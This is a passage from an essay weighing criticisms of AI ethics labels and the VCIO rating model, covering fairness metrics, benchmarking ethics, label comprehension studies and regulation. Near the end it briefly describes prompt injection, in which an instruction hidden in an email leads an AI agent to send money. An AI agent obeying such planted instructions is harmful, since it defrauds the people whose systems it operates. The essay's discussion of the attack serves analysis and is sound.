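Suppose a company sold the same person-detection software, with the invented 50% and 95% rates, for both the robot and a photo app. Under the 2025 proposal, the software could fail on justice in the robot and earn a respectable grade in the app. Under the report's rules, it would get the same bad grade in both, and a regulator could forbid its use in the robot but tolerate it in the app. The report's approach handles this case better because it takes account of context without changing what the letters mean. But it works only if the bad grade appears on the label, since a regulator who requires a B can't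 catch a failure that averaging has turned into a B.

Some differences between uses are harder to leave to a regulator. The robot's operator needs to understand its output in detail, while a civilian in the danger zone mainly needs to know what the robot is for. Martin and colleagues reject separate labels for each group, and would either count only the lowest rating or write separate answers for each. The grades in VDE SPEC 90012 also depend partly on use, because several reliability indicators assess whether the data and tests fit the product's intended operating conditions. A photo app tested on well-lit portraits and a robot tested in smoke could both earn an A, so a buyer could not tell from the grades which software detects people better.

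The MISSION KI quality standard, which VDE presents in *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), separates the analysis of context from the rating, much as the AI Ethics Impact Group intended. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a company first analyses the protection its use case needs, then rates the system with a VCIO catalogue.

Products for the same use can still be compared when thresholds are reset for each use, provided one body sets the thresholds for all suppliers. A fire service could then compare one reconnaissance robot with another, and it has little reason to compare either with a photo app. Martin and colleagues assume that "another body" will define the negative anchors, but they do not say which. If suppliers did it themselves, each could pick thresholds that suited its own product, and a B from one supplier could be worse than a C from another.

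## Critics who doubt that ethics can be measured or put on a label

Martin and colleagues think better scoring rules would fix the VCIO model. Other critics doubt that anyone should grade ethics at all. Most of them write about benchmarks, checklists or labels in general, not about the AI Ethics Impact Group, so their arguments only partly apply to its report.

### Whether there is a right answer to measure against

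LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. In machine learning, a benchmark combines a data set with a metric so that researchers can compare a model's outputs with the correct ones. A benchmark for ethics would therefore require someone to specify first which outputs are ethically correct.

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game from MIT that presents accidents a self-driving car can't avoid and asks players whom the car should spare. Researchers could score a car by how closely its choices match the average player's. They object that such a score would measure agreement with a group of people, and that what people say they would do doesn't settle what a car ought to do. Moral dilemmas also have no right answer by design. A utilitarian would push one person off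 a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five, and a Kantian would refuse. Philosophers use the case because it brings out that conflict.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark needs a ground truth, so building one for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Some philosophers disagree, holding that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Others hold that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if there are moral facts, no data set can cover every situation a system will encounter, and the rare ones may do the most harm.

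This last step proves less than they claim. Crash tests don't cover every accident either, but they still distinguish safer cars from more dangerous ones. The point about ground truth is harder to answer.

LaCroix and Luccioni, however, write about the moral quality of a model's decisions, while the VCIO model mostly grades documentation and process. People with opposite moral theories can agree on whether a developer logged the training data, because that is a matter of fact. In his slides, Hallensleben (2023) similarly separates explicit moral rules, such as "Child more important than old person", from the standardised descriptions that the label offers, such as "Privacy A, Transparency D".

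The report sometimes goes beyond description. The AI Ethics Impact Group defines an A rating as "(close to) complete value fulfilment", and says that the label and the risk assessment together "can determine whether an AI system is ethical in a given situation". Whether a system is ethical is a moral judgment, which good record-keeping can't establish.

One indicator in the justice table, on bias in the training data, has the same problem. Its best answer requires that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". These are statistical definitions of fairness that can conflict. Under demographic parity, a bank's system approves the same share of applicants from each group. Under equality of odds, it approves the same share of those who would repay in each group, and the same share of those who wouldn't.

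Suppose the system approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, whatever their group. In one group 60% would repay, and in the other 30%. The approval rates are then:

- 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 52% in the first group;
- 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 31% in the second.

Equality of odds holds and demographic parity fails. Both can hold only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if the system approves good and bad risks equally often, which would make it useless to the bank. When repayment rates differ, no useful system can earn the best answer, and somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. LaCroix and Luccioni's objection applies fully here, because nobody can make that choice by measurement.

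They recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because "values" prompts people to ask whose values they are. The report does start from six values, which the group chose by building on a meta-analysis of relevant publications, so they are largely the values of the people who wrote those publications.

### Ethics as a compliance check

Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, describes how companies that regulate themselves write codes of conduct, build the rules into products, and check compliance through boards and audits. Alpsancar argues that all three practices need continual reflection on whether the rules suit the case, but that companies leave little room for it. Alpsancar proposes moving from "checklist-ethics" to deliberation that includes the people affected.

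Alpsancar cites the report to support the claim that there is a gap between principles and practice, and again to support the claim that several plausible interpretations always compete when people turn a value into a design requirement. The AI Ethics Impact Group makes the second point itself with its example of a lake where the townspeople and the fishers want different phosphate levels.

This reply works better for the VCIO model than for the label. The group's example of minimum requirements is a water quality rating that falls when the phosphate level is bad, but the two sides at the lake disagree about which level is bad. A single letter for the lake's water quality would reflect one side's view, and a visitor who saw only the letter wouldn't know about the dispute. A determined reader could learn about it from published tables, which is more than most ethics codes offer.

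The group also warns that relying on process alone invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and moves decisions that matter to society into closed internal committees. Alpsancar has similar doubts about Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Critics say the board has drawn attention to content moderation and away from the design of the news feed.

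A public grade at least gives outsiders something to check, but it can also be used to cover up ethical problems. Kaminski, one of the report's signatories, told the University of Stuttgart that certifying AI against ethical criteria invites people to exploit grey areas, and that it is often unclear who ultimately decides.

### Whose knowledge counts

Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that ethics gains authority in technology companies when it looks like engineering, and that people's own experience loses authority as a result. He interviewed 75 technologists, 57 of them men, between early 2021 and late 2023. The task they most often called a chore was the paperwork before a release, including ethics questionnaires and model cards (short standard documents about a model). One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, did the paperwork once and was then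 given it every time.

Some interviewees gained more respect for ethics work by using numbers and automated tools. Others spoke from their own experience and found that colleagues did not treat their concerns as legitimate. Widder thinks the two are connected, because personal accounts count for less as people increasingly equate ethics with measurement.

Widder criticizes model cards and similar practices, which enthusiasts compare to nutrition labels. The comparison fits the AI Ethics Label even better, since the label reduces a system to six letter grades. Widder's interviews are good evidence of how technologists rank different kinds of knowledge, but they can't show that grades cause the ranking. Engineers might ignore personal accounts just as readily without grades. Widder also calls some measurements crucial, such as those from the Gender Shades project, which documented how facial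 recognition performs differently by gender and skin type.

The report does give affected people a role. Its justice table includes questions about whether they take part regularly and whether anyone can start an assessment for bias. A system scores lower if people must first prove that it affected them personally. But these indicators measure only whether a channel exists, so a company could score well and still reject everything submitted through it.

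Widder proposes "humble technical practices", meaning that people who make measurements should state clearly what their measurements can't capture. A label could easily do this, for example with a line on whether the assessor spoke to anyone the system affects.

### Harm before anyone uses the system

AI assurance covers audits, impact assessments, certificates and other evidence that a system is legal, ethical and technically sound. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue that assurance focuses on harm to individuals from systems in use and mostly overlooks the harm done in making them.

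Their first example is the mining of minerals for computer chips. More than 70% of the world's cobalt mining takes place in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 40,000 or more of the workers are children, some as young as six. They also cite the outsourcing of data labelling to low-income countries, notably Kenya, and the large amount of energy used to train models. A system with this history could pass the existing checks and still be labelled "ethical".

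The objection applies much more to AI assurance in general than to the report. The AI Ethics Impact Group discusses raw materials, energy, "click work in data farms", discarded hardware and a right to repair. It also describes data-labelling companies, mostly in Asia, that often deny workers a minimum wage. In VDE SPEC 90012, Hauschke and Hildebrandt grade supply chains and ecology too.

The report's labour indicator measures whether anyone has evaluated working conditions, and evaluation by outsiders earns the top grade. A company could get that grade even if its evaluators found terrible conditions and it changed nothing. Yet the group itself argued for minimum requirements on the grounds that a developer who tests for bias and leaves it in place has achieved nothing. The report also has no indicators for energy or mining. VDE SPEC 90012 averages ecology with bias and labour into a single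 letter, so a buyer who sees a C can't tell which of the three is the problem.

### How people read AI labels

Even a sound grade is of little use if people misread it. In 2025 Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, reported on interviews with 16 practitioners, 14 of them men, whom they had recruited through mailing lists and social media. One was a beginner, four used ready-made AI services, eight had done basic machine learning and three were experts. The interviewees looked at prototype labels for two image-recognition models:

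| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per image | 0.61 watt-seconds | 1.64 watt-seconds |
| Running time per image | 1.29 seconds | 2.35 seconds |

The model with the A makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the one with the C, because the overall grade also rewards speed and low energy use. (The AI Ethics Label has no overall grade, which avoids this particular trap.)

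The interviewees then compared the labels with a research paper, a blog article, a model card and other sources. They found labels most useful for communication between experts and non-experts, and for decision-makers without technical training. They liked how quickly they could take in the information, but some misunderstood parts of it.

The labels also nudged interviewees towards sustainability. Fischer and colleagues welcome this, but it lets whoever sets the weights influence what buyers care about. The interviewees' trust depended on how usable and credible a label seemed. According to the Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*, they were also asked which kind of institution they would trust most to issue one. Opinions were divided between self-certification and an outside certifier, so the study doesn't settle who should award the grades, a question the AI Ethics Impact Group had left open.

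This offers modest support for labels that rate technical performance, but it doesn't address privacy or justice. Fischer had helped develop the labels being tested, five of the 16 interviewees were former colleagues of the researchers, and most interviewees had a technical background.

The evidence for larger claims about trust is mixed. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Scharowski and colleagues that found positive effects of AI certification labels in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, and a 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues that found none. Neither result would show that a graded label works, because a good one should not only raise people's trust in a system with an A but also lower it in a system with an F.

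Research on labels for online content points to more practical problems, although these labels do not rate AI systems. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, notes that users can overlook common warnings about disinformation. The European Commission tested icons for AI-generated content and found that people understood them better next to a short text such as "modified", according to Emerging Europe's *Europe’s AI labelling rules arrive*. The AI Ethics Label also prints a word beside each letter, but "accountability" needs more explanation than "modified".

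### The legal case for a label

Some lawyers favour labels as a way to fill gaps in regulation, a reason that doesn't depend on measuring ethics. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 banned some uses of AI and set mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, but it left many other systems largely without AI-specific rules, including some that could seriously affect fundamental rights. In *Regulating AI. A label to complete the proposed Act on Artificial Intelligence*, Stuurman and Lachaud (2022) discuss a voluntary label as a way to protect people from the risks of these medium-risk and low-risk systems.

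Stuurman and Lachaud make this case for labels in general. The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted regulators to require grades where the risks were higher, whereas Stuurman and Lachaud would leave the riskiest systems to the law and use a label for the rest. MISSION KI later aimed its standard at those lower-risk systems too.

A company with poor grades can leave a voluntary label off its product. Manufacturers can't do this with the EU energy label. A voluntary AI label would protect people only if enough companies used it that buyers treated a missing label as a warning.

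### Grades for systems that change

An energy label also works because a refrigerator stays much the same after someone buys it. Bitkom's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI*, a 2026 guideline from Germany's digital industry association, describes trust in AI as "a managed outcome" and no longer as a property of a system. Risks arise from how a model interacts with data, users and other software, so a single check before release is not enough.

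The problem is greatest with AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. Suppose a company connects a language model with good grades to its email and payment systems. The model hasn't changed, but an attacker can now hide an instruction in an email that leads the model to send money. Bitkom considers this attack, known as prompt injection, an unsolved problem.

Bitkom objects to one-time validation in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, similarly objected to the draft AI Act, arguing that AI is not a one-off product and passes between many parties. Alpsancar concludes that ethical assessments should be provisional, and cites Hubig, whose work the VCIO model is based on.

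The report is only partly open to this objection. The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted assessors to be able to grade a system before anyone used it, and gave the grades no expiry date. But several of the report's indicators cover continuing work, such as monitoring a learning system in its environment or repeating checks for bias. The payment example would also rank as riskier in the risk matrix, because the system acts without a human in between. A regulator could then demand better grades for the new use, but the matrix can't correct a grade that is out of date.

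Bitkom's alternative risks the fig leaf behaviour that the group warned about, because it relies on companies' own policies, monitoring and escalation procedures, which a buyer usually can't inspect. Under MISSION KI, a grade applies to one version and lapses after a substantial change. Such a grade would preserve some outside control if an independent assessor awarded it. But a company that gives its agent new tools every month might need a new assessment just as often.
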